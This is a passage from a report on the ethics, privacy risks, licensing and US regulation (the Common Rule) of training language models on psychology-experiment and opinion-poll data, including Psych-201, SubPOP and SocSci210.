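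This kind of testing makes far less of participants' data public than Psych-201 does. Hewitt and colleagues compared average effects, so they did not need to publish any individual's answers. Psych-201 releases participants' whole sessions. Developers may then train later models on them, which would end the studies' value as unseen tests. Psych-201's restricted test set delays this for a small share of the participants.

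### Children and patients

Binz and colleagues present Psych-201's wider age range as an improvement, and scientifically it is. At least ten entries concern children or adolescents. One examines whether children pick up accidental patterns in a series of choices, and another examines how they bet when they know the odds.

Young children cannot give legally valid consent, so a parent or guardian normally gives permission. A child old enough to follow an explanation also agrees, which researchers call assent. The Psych-201 paper mentions neither permission nor assent, and the contribution rules include no questions about them. The original articles may describe what parents signed, but a parent who approved a short game about learning is unlikely to have considered that the child's data might go into a public training set for AI.

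A child who was nine in a study published in 2016 was an adult by the time Psych-201 appeared. She has never agreed as an adult to the use of her data, and the rules made no provision for asking her. Nobody can ask her now if the original laboratory has deleted its list of names, as ethics boards often encourage.

There is a reasonable case for including children anyway. Binz and colleagues hope that simulated learners will help schools design better curricula, and a simulation built only on adults would be a poor guide to how a nine-year-old learns. Leaving children out would spare them a small risk but might leave them with worse tools. This is a stronger argument for collecting new data with permission for this use than for reusing old data without it.

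The clinical data come from two kinds of study. Some studies compare people with and without a diagnosis, including one on depression. More studies recruited ordinary volunteers and used questionnaires to measure symptoms such as worry, social anxiety or paranoia. A questionnaire score is not a diagnosis, but few people would want a high paranoia score linked to their name. The repository had optional fields for both diagnoses and symptom scores, and its example was scores from an anxiety questionnaire.

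Binz and colleagues suggest that models could simulate patients so psychiatrists can practise on difficult cases. Someone who joined a depression study to help other patients might be glad of that. But the training part of Psych-201 is public, so insurers can download it too.

### How little it takes to single someone out

The optional fields also included age and nationality. Suppose Ana, who is Portuguese, joins an online study of learning and depression with 2,000 participants, and a pooled dataset lists her age, nationality and diagnosis. Assume that participants' ages are spread evenly over 50 years, 2% of participants are Portuguese, 5% share her diagnosis, and these three traits are unrelated.

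| What someone knows about Ana | Expected number of other participants who match | Chance that she is the only match |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 | practically zero |
| Age and nationality | 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 | 45% |
| Age, nationality and diagnosis | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 96% |

The middle row is the most worrying case. A colleague who knows that Ana took part, how old she is and where she comes from has a 45% chance of finding exactly one record that fits, which would reveal her diagnosis. A stranger who doesn't know that she took part would find it much harder to link the record to her, because it could belong to any of the thousands of people in Portugal who share her age and diagnosis.

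This estimate depends on assumptions about how the researchers recruited people. If they had recruited half their sample through a clinic for Ana's condition, an average of 0.4 other people would match her on all three details, and the chance that she was the only match would drop to 67%. If they had recruited mainly in Portugal, she would be much harder to single out.

Pooling the studies does not hide Ana either, because every transcript is labeled with its experiment. In a dataset the size of Psych-201 with the same proportions, about four other people would match her on all three details, but anyone who knows which study she joined can ignore the transcripts from other studies.

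Taking this risk seems to bring very little benefit. Binz and colleagues tested whether personal details help a model predict what an individual will do. Before each transcript they inserted a short mock interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnosis and questionnaire scores, where available. The benefit was practically zero, ranging from d = −0.02 to 0.02, and was no larger in the developmental experiments, where age should matter most. A model trained on these details might do better than one that only receives them in its prompt, and the group hopes to build models of individuals. Even so, the group could have left these fields out of the public file and offered them under controlled access.

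Removing the fields would not be enough, because someone can still use the choices to link a transcript to a fuller copy of the data, as with Psych-101. Suppose Ana made 30 choices between two options. If everyone chose at random, there would be 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, equally likely sequences. Real people tend to agree, which makes their records less distinctive. If a share q of participants picks the more popular option each time, two people make the same choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the same 30 choices with probability (q² + (1 − q)²)³⁰.

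| Share picking the popular option | Chance that two people make the same 30 choices | Expected matches among 1,999 others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.000002 |
| 70% | 1 in 12.5 million | 0.0002 |
| 90% | 1 in 385 | 5 |

These figures assume that everyone answers the same 30 questions in the same order, that each choice is independent of the others, and that both copies are complete. If the questions are so easy that nine people in ten agree, 30 choices would often fail to single Ana out. If the questions are any less obvious, 30 choices would almost certainly identify her. The average participant in Psych-201 gave about 125 responses.

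Under the contribution rules, researchers were supposed to randomise the names of the options for each participant, so the key that Ana pressed as S might appear as K. This offers no real protection, because the transcript still describes both options, and even someone who ignored the descriptions would have only two ways to match the new letters to the original ones. Reaction times, another optional field, are more distinctive than choices. If each had 1,000 equally likely values, five of them would form 10¹⁵ possible sequences.

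If someone matches Ana's record to another copy of the same data, what they learn about her depends on what that copy contains. A public spreadsheet may add her country or her Prolific number, whereas a laboratory's private file may have her name. Leaving aside anything a trained model might leak, participants in unpublished studies can be harder to identify because there may be no other public copy to match. But the repository asked contributors for a link to the original data, and a working link removes that protection.

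## Opinion polls and survey experiments used to train and align models

Volunteers for psychology experiments rarely resemble the population as a whole, whereas pollsters work hard to recruit a representative sample. Pew Research Center, a non-profit American polling organisation, selects the roughly 10,000 members of its American Trends Panel at random from across the country. Pollsters then weight the answers, so if young men are 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each young man's answer counts double.

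Model builders use polls to predict how a group would answer a new question, to check whose opinions a model's answers resemble, and to move those answers closer to a population's. Ordinary training text is poorly suited to these tasks because it overrepresents some groups, underrepresents others, and rarely links an opinion to the kind of person who holds it, as Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*.

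### Testing whose opinions a model reflects

Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA to compare a language model's answers with those of people in different countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) describes the dataset, which has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. For each question, the researchers recorded the percentage of each country's respondents who chose each option. They then put the questions to one of Anthropic's assistants and recorded the probability it gave to each option. Their similarity score is 1 when these probabilities match a country's percentages exactly, and it falls as the two diverge.

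The assistant's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but sometimes still differed widely from them. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the assistant gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

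When Durmus and colleagues asked the assistant to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes much too far. Without this prompt, it gave a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave 73.9%, though only about 31% of Russians hold that view. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring the answers closest to those of people who speak those languages.

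These results describe one model from 2023, so they are a poor guide to current assistants, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer one. The test does not change the model's parameters, but other researchers have used the same sort of data for training. Suh and colleagues cite two projects that fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey to bring the models' answers closer to those of a culture or country.

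### SubPOP: training on percentages

Suh and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a model that could predict the answers of groups within one country. The training portion of their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, asked between February 2020 and August 2023 according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets*. It gives the weighted answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans, college graduates and Muslims. Each of the roughly 71,000 training examples has a group, a question and the percentage of the group that chose each option.

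To measure success, Suh and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the response scale, on average, for the prediction to match reality. If 60% of people say yes and a model predicts 90%, then 30% of the answers have to move the whole length of the scale, and the distance is 0.30. They tested the models on OpinionQA, an older set of about 500 questions from the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC runs at the University of Chicago. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3 70B (lower is better):

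| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning closed between two-fifths and half of the gap between the best prompt and a sample of real people. In a smaller model, it also helped with groups not in the training data, such as people under 30. The remaining errors are still too large to publish the predictions as a poll. Suh and colleagues recommend using the method to try out questions and decide which groups to survey more heavily, not to replace respondents.

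### SocSci210: training on individual answers

A group at Stanford University trained on individual people's answers instead. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 210 experiments from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme of the US National Science Foundation. TESS experiments run on nationally representative samples, and different participants typically read different messages before they answer the same questions. The Stanford dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants. (That total equals the average study size multiplied by 210, so it presumably counts anyone who took part in two studies twice.)

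Kolluri and colleagues had an AI agent convert the files, whereas the Helmholtz group had transcribed Psych-101 by hand. Each training example describes a participant, the message and the question, and ends with the participant's answer. In one example from the paper, the participant is a 42-year-old conservative Black woman who lives in a metropolitan area and has an income of $150,000 to $175,000. She reads that few young Americans have any savings, then rates her worry about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7.

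Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40. Their best model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.205 to 0.151, an improvement of 26%, although the figure in the abstract of the conference version is 36%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.174. Before this training, Qwen did no better than assuming that people spread their answers evenly over the scale, which gives 0.203.

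The model's accuracy at predicting individuals also fell slightly, from 72.9% to 69.5%, on a measure where 100% means no error. Matching the spread of people's answers can increase the error on individuals. Suppose equal numbers of people answer 3, 4 and 5. A model that always predicts 4 is wrong by 0.67 on average, while one that reproduces the spread is wrong by 0.89, because it sometimes predicts a 3 for someone who answers 5. A different training method raised individual accuracy to 74.0%, but its predicted distributions were less accurate.

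A bigger limitation is that the Wasserstein distance is a poor measure of whether the model understands the experiment. Suppose a message shifts opinion by 2% of the scale. A model that ignored the message but got everything else right would score 0 for people who had not read it and 0.02 for people who had, for an average of 0.01. That would look like an excellent result, even though the model had missed the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

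### What changes when a model sees individuals

Suppose a poll asks five Southerners whether to raise the minimum wage.

| Age | Gender | Religion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | woman | atheist | yes |
| 36 | man | Protestant | yes |
| 47 | woman | Protestant | no |
| 58 | man | Muslim | yes |
| 71 | man | Protestant | no |

SubPOP would turn this into a single training example about Southerners, with 60% yes and 40% no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

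0.6 ln(0.6/p) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − p))

This is 0 for p = 0.6 and 0.31 for p = 0.9. Training in the style of SocSci210 would use five examples, each with the same penalty as in Centaur's training. If the five rows said only "Southerner", the average penalty would be

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This expression is 0.67 higher than the first for every value of p, so both are lowest at p = 0.6 and the model learns the same thing from either. The personal detail in the rows does matter, because if they include age, gender and religion, the model can learn how a 58-year-old Muslim man is likely to answer.

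The two kinds of data also differ in how well they protect privacy. Someone who knows that this man took part can find his answer in the rows but can't work it out from "60% yes". However, a percentage for a small enough group can reveal his answer too. He is the only Muslim who took part, so adding "Muslims: 100% yes" to the published figures would reveal it.

SubPOP includes some small groups. In one survey that Suh and colleagues describe, Muslims were 0.7% of respondents and atheists 0.6%, which would be 35 and 30 people in a poll of 5,000. A reader can work out someone's answer from a group's percentage only if everyone in the group gave the same answer or the reader already knows how all the others answered. SubPOP therefore adds very little privacy risk, especially as Pew Research Center already publishes panel members' individual answers with names removed. However, Pew never releases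 certain surveys of rare populations, such as foreign policy experts.

The difference between training on percentages and training on individual responses also matters for consent. People who answer a poll expect to see the percentages in the news, so a model trained on percentages uses figures meant for the public. They are less likely to have expected a company to train a model on their age, income, politics and answers together. Withdrawal is also easier to handle with percentages. If one person leaves a group of 1,000, the group's percentages change by at most about 0.1 points, so there is almost nothing from that person to remove from the model.

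Reporting poll results as percentages protects individual respondents, but not the groups they belong to. A model that predicts Muslims' opinions well can affect Muslims who never answered a poll, and the respondents' anonymity and consent don't protect them.

### Do the derived datasets respect the source terms?

The World Values Survey asks people who download its files to agree to use the data only for non-profit purposes, to cite the source and not to redistribute the files. In the catalogue entry for *World Values Survey (1981-2022). Trend File WVS1-7 Trend File*, Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues (2024) also rule out commercial use.

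Pew Research Center is more permissive about its global surveys. Its *Terms of Use* (2018) allow people to modify the data and make derivatives, and do not forbid commercial use. Users may publish excerpts but not a whole dataset or most of one. They may not try to identify respondents, and they must print a disclaimer that Pew bears no responsibility for their analysis.

GlobalOpinionQA draws on both sources. In *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) release the dataset under a Creative Commons licence with attribution, non-commercial and share-alike terms. The dataset seems to respect the limits on redistribution, since it contains country percentages rather than respondents' records. Whether the research had a non-profit purpose is less clear, because the World Values Survey's conditions do not define "non-profit purposes". The researchers gave the dataset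 away and used it to look for bias, but they work for a company that sells the kind of model they were testing.

The dataset's non-commercial Creative Commons licence is stricter than Pew requires for its questions, which make up 86% of the total. But Pew's licence cannot be passed on to others, so the Creative Commons licence arguably covers only what Durmus and colleagues added. They printed Pew's disclaimer in their paper but not on the dataset card, which has a different disclaimer about the limits of surveys as tests for models. This is a small lapse, though most people who download the dataset will see only the card.

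The American Trends Panel has separate terms. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues' *Dataset Card for SubPOP* requires users to register, to use the data only for research or personal non-commercial purposes, and to acknowledge that the polling organisations own the data. This is the most careful of the three releases, but its conditions leave open whether someone who trains a model on SubPOP may sell the model. The terms of ICPSR, a large American archive of social science data, mention AI training, but Pew's general terms and the World Values Survey's conditions do not.

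SocSci210 has the most detailed data, but its terms of use are the vaguest. In their ethics statement, Kolluri and colleagues write that they followed the relevant data policies and that the TESS experiments are public and meet established ethical and privacy standards. They do not explain what TESS permits, and the statement names no licence for the dataset or the models. As with Psych-101, the public files may still carry restrictions, so a company wanting to build a product on SocSci210 would need to ask TESS.

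### What the respondents were told

Pew Research Center's *Terms and Conditions for participation in the American Trends Panel* promise members a cheque or gift code for each online survey they complete, and let them skip surveys or leave the panel. Its *Privacy Statement for American Trends Panel Members* (2024) promises that Pew will use their personal and demographic information only for non-profit research, and warns that it may publicly release their answers in de-identified form. The statement does not mention AI.

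That version is more recent than the surveys in SubPOP. Pew Research Center's (2020) statement, from near the start of the period, opens the same way, inviting members to join "a major national research effort". SubPOP fits that description fairly well, since it comes from university researchers who want to improve surveys. A commercial product would not fit it, but Pew's promise about non-profit research binds only Pew, not other people who download the public file.

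### Who benefits?

Respondents may well benefit from this use of their answers. Durmus and colleagues fear that an assistant that treats one country's opinions as normal may nudge everyone else towards them. Its makers can hardly correct this without knowing what other people think, and polls are among the fairest evidence they could use. Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small Llama model improved its predictions for all 22 groups, closing 38% to 54% of the gap to a sample of real people.

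Still, predicting what a group thinks is different from serving it. A company can model Muslim opinion very well and never use that model to improve its answers to Muslims. Most people also wouldn't want an assistant whose own views simply matched the polls. If it answered Russians in proportion to Russian opinion, it would tell about three in ten of those who asked that sex between unmarried adults is immoral. Survey data helps much more directly with behavioural alignment, which means matching the answers people give, than with making a model follow human values.

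A respondent could also object that she agreed to describe her opinions, not to help build a product that might replace her in the next poll or be used to work out how to change her mind.

The worry about being replaced has some basis. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes simulated people who matched real people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as those people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. It adds that the right baseline is unclear, because a model can score well just by giving the most common answers. According to *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, the emerging consensus is that models may never be good substitutes when the aim is to learn something new about people. Researchers would still need human answers to check the simulation. Pew does not use AI to create or model public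 opinion.

None of this will stop a client who wants a cheap answer and doesn't check it. The likely harm to respondents is that their views count for less. A model trained on polls from 2020 to 2023 reflects what Americans thought about vaccines and the economy during the pandemic. If a politician consults it instead of commissioning a new poll, people who have since changed their minds have no chance to report their new views.

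Persuasion is the more serious concern with SocSci210, because many of its experiments test how a message changes people's answers. Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on three-quarters of the conditions in their experiments (mostly different messages) and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063, a far better result than on entirely new experiments. A campaign could test some messages on real people and use a model like this to guess how other messages would do. The model might still miss small differences between messages, and it is not very good at predicting individuals' answers. GPT-4 could forecast the effects of messages in Hewitt and colleagues' study without such training, so withholding SocSci210 would not remove the danger. Someone could still reasonably refuse to help improve these forecasts.

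Pollsters could ask participants for permission to use their answers to train AI, for example on a panel's sign-up form. The PRISM project recruited people specifically to give feedback on language models. Developers might not need many people to agree, because Kolluri and colleagues found that their models improved little when trained on more than the first 10% of participants in each experiment. Those who agreed might hold different opinions from those who refused, but pollsters already use weights to correct for that kind of imbalance.

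## United States research rules and reuse without new consent

American law rarely requires psychologists and pollsters to ask participants before training a model on their old answers. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, allows most reuse of de-identified data without new consent or ethics review, and it does not apply to most companies.

The rule is a series of tests, and a project that any one of them excludes needs no further review. Suppose a team at an American university downloads Ana's 100 gambles from the Open Science Framework and uses a federal grant to fine-tune a model on them. The rule could apply to the team because of the grant. Section 46.101(a) covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the government's online text of the regulation.

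### Is training a model research?

Section 46.102(l) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The university team easily meets this definition if it plans to publish a paper on how people make choices.

When a company uses the same file to train a model it plans to sell, the work is harder to classify as research. The company works systematically, but it may keep what it learns to itself. Under the University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025), which researchers there use to decide whether they need ethics review, research should expand the knowledge base of a scholarly field, which a secret product does not obviously do.

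SACHRP, a committee of outside experts that advised the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on research ethics, leaned the other way. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) accepts that building an algorithm is not research if the developer will apply it only to the original dataset. If the developer means to use it on other people, the committee compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and wants the same degree of oversight. An earlier version of the advice, which the committee approved in July 2022 and HHS still posts, does not contain this argument.

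SACHRP's reading seems the better one for a model like Centaur, since such a model is meant to predict people it has never seen. But the committee could only advise, and the answer makes no practical difference for most companies, because a company that spends its own money is outside the Common Rule whether or not its work counts as research. So is a hobbyist who downloads Ana's file at home. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for the medical products it regulates. Universities can choose to go further, and the University of Washington applies the Common Rule's definitions to everything the FDA doesn't regulate.

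### Is Ana a human subject?

Under section 46.102(e), Ana could count as a human subject in two ways. The first requires an investigator to obtain information through "intervention or interaction" with a living person and then use it. The laboratory that ran the experiment did this, but the team that downloaded the file has never interacted with her.

The second applies when an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information". The information must be both identifiable and private. Information is private if, for example, a person provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that nobody will make it public. It is identifiable if the investigator "may readily" ascertain whose it is.

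Ana agreed to share her data in an open repository, so she can hardly expect it to stay private. The University of Washington advises its researchers that work with widely available datasets does not involve human subjects, and it generally lets them decide for themselves whether this applies to their project. Under a policy like that, the team can start training without telling the ethics board about the project.

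It is less clear whether Ana's file is identifiable, because it gives her age and country and the regulation does not define "readily". Under the University of Washington's worksheet, coded data count as non-identifiable in some cases, such as when the key linking codes to people has been destroyed or its holder has signed an agreement not to release it to the team.

Some contributors to projects such as Psych-201 submitted their own experiments. A co-author who ran the original study obtained the data by interacting with the participants, and may still hold the key linking the data to their identities. If American rules applied, that co-author's involvement could make the participants human subjects again, even though a stranger's use of the same downloaded file would not.

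SACHRP rejected the argument that photographs of faces are not really "about" anyone when researchers have no interest in the people shown as individuals. A developer with no interest in Ana as an individual might make the same argument about training data. The committee did not think the drafters had meant to raise the question, and it thought asking it would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions.

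### The exemption for secondary research

Even if an ethics board decided that Ana was a human subject, the project would almost certainly be exempt. Section 46.104(d)(4) exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that meets any one of four conditions. Two of them concern health information under separate privacy rules and data that the government collected. The other two matter here:

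- The information is "publicly available".
- The investigator records it so that nobody can readily ascertain who the subjects are, does not contact them and will not re-identify them.

On a plain reading, the first of these covers data that a researcher made public after promising participants confidentiality. Suppose Ana's form had promised that only the laboratory would see her answers, but the researcher posted them anyway. Her answers would arguably still be private information, because she gave them for a specific purpose and reasonably expected them to stay confidential. They would also be publicly available, so anyone could use them without review. Apart from such cases, the exemption looks redundant, since public data are mostly not private.

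Section 46.104(b) also allows this exemption for research covered by the extra federal protections for children, so using a nine-year-old's choices requires no more review than using Ana's.

The outcome depends mostly on which copy of the data the team uses:

| What the team trains on | Human subjects? | Exempt? | Must anyone ask Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public file | Probably not | Yes, if it came to that | No |
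| A de-identified file from an archive that withholds the key | No | Yes, if it came to that | No |
| The laboratory's private file, with names left out of the team's copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| The laboratory's private file, with names kept | Yes | No | Yes, unless she gave broad consent or a board waives consent |

An archive can add conditions of its own, as the National Institutes of Health does for some data.

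Only the last row leads to an ordinary review, and the board may still waive consent under section 46.116(f). To do so, it must find that the risk is minimal, that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver or without identifiable data, and that the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, participants must also get further information afterwards. SACHRP thought it "very likely" that AI research would qualify. But a team that keeps names it doesn't need may not qualify, because it could practicably do the research without them. Removing the names would move the project up a row and out of review.

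### What American consent forms have to include

In American law, broad consent is a procedure for storing and reusing identifiable information, set out in section 46.116(d), and is more specific than the box Ana ticked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, researchers who want to reuse such information without broad consent must find the participants and ask them, obtain a waiver or remove the identifiers. Researchers don't need broad consent to use Ana's file because it is de-identified.

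Researchers who use the procedure must describe the types of research in enough detail that "a reasonable person would expect" the consent to permit them. They must also explain what kinds of institution might use the data and for how long, and warn participants that they might have refused some of the studies if they had known the details. A 2019 consent form for "studies of decision-making" would probably not lead a reasonable person to expect a commercial model of human behaviour, though a form that mentioned computer models and companies might.

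Researchers have a good reason not to ask participants for broad consent. If a participant refuses, no board can later waive consent for the use of her identifiable data, whereas a researcher who never asked can still apply for a waiver. The law firm McDermott, in *HHS Finalizes Common Rule Overhaul*, doubted that broad consent would save researchers much work compared with existing routes such as waivers. A refusal also protects the participant less than she might think, because researchers can still use her data if they remove the identifying details.

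Far more participants should see the notice that section 46.116(b)(9) requires. If a study collects identifiable private information, the researchers must give participants one of two statements. The first says that researchers might remove identifiers and then reuse the data, or share them with others, for future research "without additional informed consent". The second says that nobody will use or distribute the data for future research, even with identifiers removed. People who dislike the first statement can decline to join the study, but the rule gives them no right to join and opt out of reuse.

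Researchers need not give either statement to many psychology volunteers. Studies that a board first approved before 21 January 2019 can stay under the older rules, and these include many of the experiments in Psych-101. Newer studies are often exempt from the consent requirements. Section 46.104(d)(3) exempts brief, harmless tasks with adults who agree in advance, if the researchers record no identities or if disclosure would do no damage. One of the regulation's examples is deciding how to split a small amount of cash with someone else, which is fairly similar to choosing between £5 and a gamble.

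Neither statement mentions AI or companies. Section 46.116(c)(7) provides for telling participants that their biospecimens, such as blood, may be used for commercial profit and whether the participants will share in that profit. There is no equivalent notice for a person's voice, choices or opinions.

The phrase "future research" again raises the question of whether making a product counts as research. If it does, the first statement covers training, and the exemption probably does too. If it doesn't, nobody warned the participant about training, but the Common Rule doesn't govern it either, and in both cases she has no right to a say.

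### The definition that agencies were supposed to revisit

Almost everything above depends on what "identifiable" means, and the drafters of the revised rule expected that meaning to change. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences quotes their aim of keeping the rule "aligned with the evolving understanding of the concept of identifiability".

Section 46.102(e)(7) requires the federal agencies that apply the rule to consult experts, including experts in re-identification, and re-examine the definition of "identifiable private information" within a year and at least every four years after that. They must also assess which analytic techniques can generate identifiable information, publish a list of those techniques for public comment and keep it on a website. Even counting from January 2019, when institutions generally had to start complying, the first re-examination was due by January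 2020 and the second by January 2024.

In October 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination "overdue" and urged the health secretary to carry it out. The agencies do not appear to have published a re-examination or a list since then, and the duty remained unchanged in the regulation as of June 2026.

If the agencies put matching participants' choices against a fuller copy of a dataset on such a list, investigators using data like that in Psych-101 could no longer assume that deleting participant numbers was enough to make the data unidentifiable. They would still have to decide whether learning someone's age and country amounts to identifying that person.

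Beyond re-identification, SACHRP asked whether researchers could combine large datasets to create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rules for real ones. Centaur comes close to this description. The committee also recommended defining public and private information more clearly, since people now have to disclose so much to take part in ordinary life. It called the existing approach "not necessarily wrong" but complained that the exemptions came before big data and AI, so that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective".

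HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) discussed some of these questions at a workshop in 2024. According to OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), the speakers included the senior chair of Mass General Brigham's ethics boards, who spoke about how AI tests ideas of identifiability, a law professor, who spoke about disclosing AI to participants, and a consultant, who gave a talk titled "Data Privacy Isn't as Important as You Think". The office holds these workshops for open discussion, so this one did not change any requirements.

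Since then, the government has lost most of the people who might have acted. HHS ended SACHRP on 31 March 2025, 22 years after its creation. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) lists AI among the subjects of the committee's recent work. That July, the research protections office lost its director, Molly Klote, after six months in the job. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a staff member to study parts of the revised rule. The campaign group Public Citizen says the office had about 10 staff in 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength.

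### What universities now tell researchers

With no new federal guidance, university ethics offices have written their own. PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, produced shared tools with 14 institutions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)/Big Data IRB Collaborative Working Group*. One is a 2023 worksheet for deciding whether secondary use of data with AI involves human subjects under the HHS definition. The worksheet helps boards apply that definition consistently, but a working group cannot change the definition.

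Universities have moved furthest on consent wording. A guide that Rutgers completed in November 2025 offers the sentence "We may continue using your de-identified data to improve AI systems". It also suggests telling participants that a tool might become part of a commercial product, and whether they will receive any of the profit. The University of Kentucky's wording is blunter: "You will not receive financial benefits from these developments." Federal rules require this kind of notice only for blood and tissue, but both universities extend it to ordinary data.

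Other universities give instructions rather than sample sentences. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs, in its *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), tells researchers to inform participants if their data will train future AI models. Northern Kentucky University is considerably stricter than the Common Rule, requiring researchers to tell participants if the data or models may be reused and to seek approval for the later studies.

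Participants' data can also end up in a model when researchers only want help with analysis. In sample wording, the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse (2025) warns that survey answers submitted to ChatGPT "can't be individually removed" and may train the tool. Rutgers tells researchers who use an outside transcription service to state whether the service will train on the recordings.

The most detailed advice on trained models comes from Emory University. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) is a set of slides by a radiology professor who reviews studies there. The slides give Huang's personal view, not Emory's official policy. Emory's form for AI studies has an item on whether the team will keep the model or its weights. Huang explains why with a question: "Could keeping the model create a realistic privacy or reuse issue?"

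In one of Huang's examples, a team fine-tunes a language model on identifiable clinical notes to predict Alzheimer's risk. The team then deletes the notes from the training workspace but keeps the weights on a local server, doesn't distribute the model, and must check it for memorisation before any reuse. If a patient later withdraws, the researchers can delete her notes, but this doesn't change the model already trained on them. Huang advises them to explain this on the consent form and adds, "Do not promise retraining unless it is feasible." A specialist should usually review a plan to distribute a model that may disclose what it learned from identifiable data, but a study that runs a fixed model on de-identified data normally doesn't need this review.

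The University of Washington has changed its definition of identifiable data. Since August 2025, it has treated some de-identified data from its medical system as identifiable when a medical school researcher uses them with AI and re-identification would expose sensitive information, such as health records. The policy does not apply if the data stay in a secure university environment or if a certified intermediary has judged the risk of re-identification to be low. Federal agencies were supposed to consider a similar change nationally.

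Local rules create the "patchwork of inconsistent protections" that SACHRP warned about. A patient's de-identified scan may need review in Seattle but not at a university elsewhere. New consent wording also doesn't protect people who signed older forms.

### Should reuse stay exempt?

The case for the exemption is strong for data like Ana's. A record of gambles can do her little harm, and other researchers can learn from it without taking up another volunteer's time. If finding and emailing each of the 60,092 people in Psych-101 to ask for new consent took five minutes, the job would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Most of the emails would probably go unanswered, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't. Laboratories would also have to keep names and addresses for years, which is a larger privacy risk than many of the studies pose.

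A formal review might not change much either. SACHRP expected boards to class most of this work as minimal risk because data collection and use are now part of everyday life. This reasoning is somewhat circular. Section 46.102(j) compares the risks of research with those "ordinarily encountered in daily life", so the more data companies collect about everyone, the more easily a researcher's use qualifies as minimal risk.

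Critics have a better argument about harms to groups. Under section 46.111(a)(2), boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. They may count benefits to society in a study's favour, but SACHRP thought that most boards would read this provision as barring them from considering harms from profiling a group. No board would have to weigh how a model trained on polls affects the groups whose opinions it predicts. The committee cited genomic research at Arizona State University on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe as a case where a community objected to how its members' data were used. Tribal nations, unlike most other groups, can set additional rules for research under their own law.

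Resnik and colleagues also think this provision restricts boards too much. They want boards to consider telling new participants that researchers or companies may train AI on their data, and letting them opt out where possible. For people already enrolled, boards may have to choose between informing them and granting a waiver.

The high cost of recontacting participants justifies the exemption for old data, but new consent forms should still mention reuse. Adding a sentence like Rutgers' takes almost no effort, and an opt-out box takes little more if the laboratory removes the data of participants who tick it before posting the file. Exempting a public file of gambles seems easier to defend than exempting de-identified therapy transcripts, yet the federal test is the same for both. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the amount of review to a project's stage and its possible effects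 on people, which would allow review boards to treat the two differently.

### A committee for what ethics boards need not review

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit in Washington, has tried to fill part of the gap with an Ethical Data Use Committee. Sara Jordan, the organisation's senior counsel for AI and ethics, describes it in PRIM&R's *Research Using Secondary Data*. The committee offers to review projects in which companies share data with researchers, projects that train AI on secondary data, and projects that use corporate or academic data to develop products with new ethical problems. Someone pooling data from psychology experiments could apply, as could a company building a product from that data.

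The committee works much like an ethics board. Its members and outside experts assess a proposal against principles such as privacy, justice and avoiding harm, and try to reach a consensus. Unlike an ethics board, it can only recommend changes, so applicants can ignore its advice.

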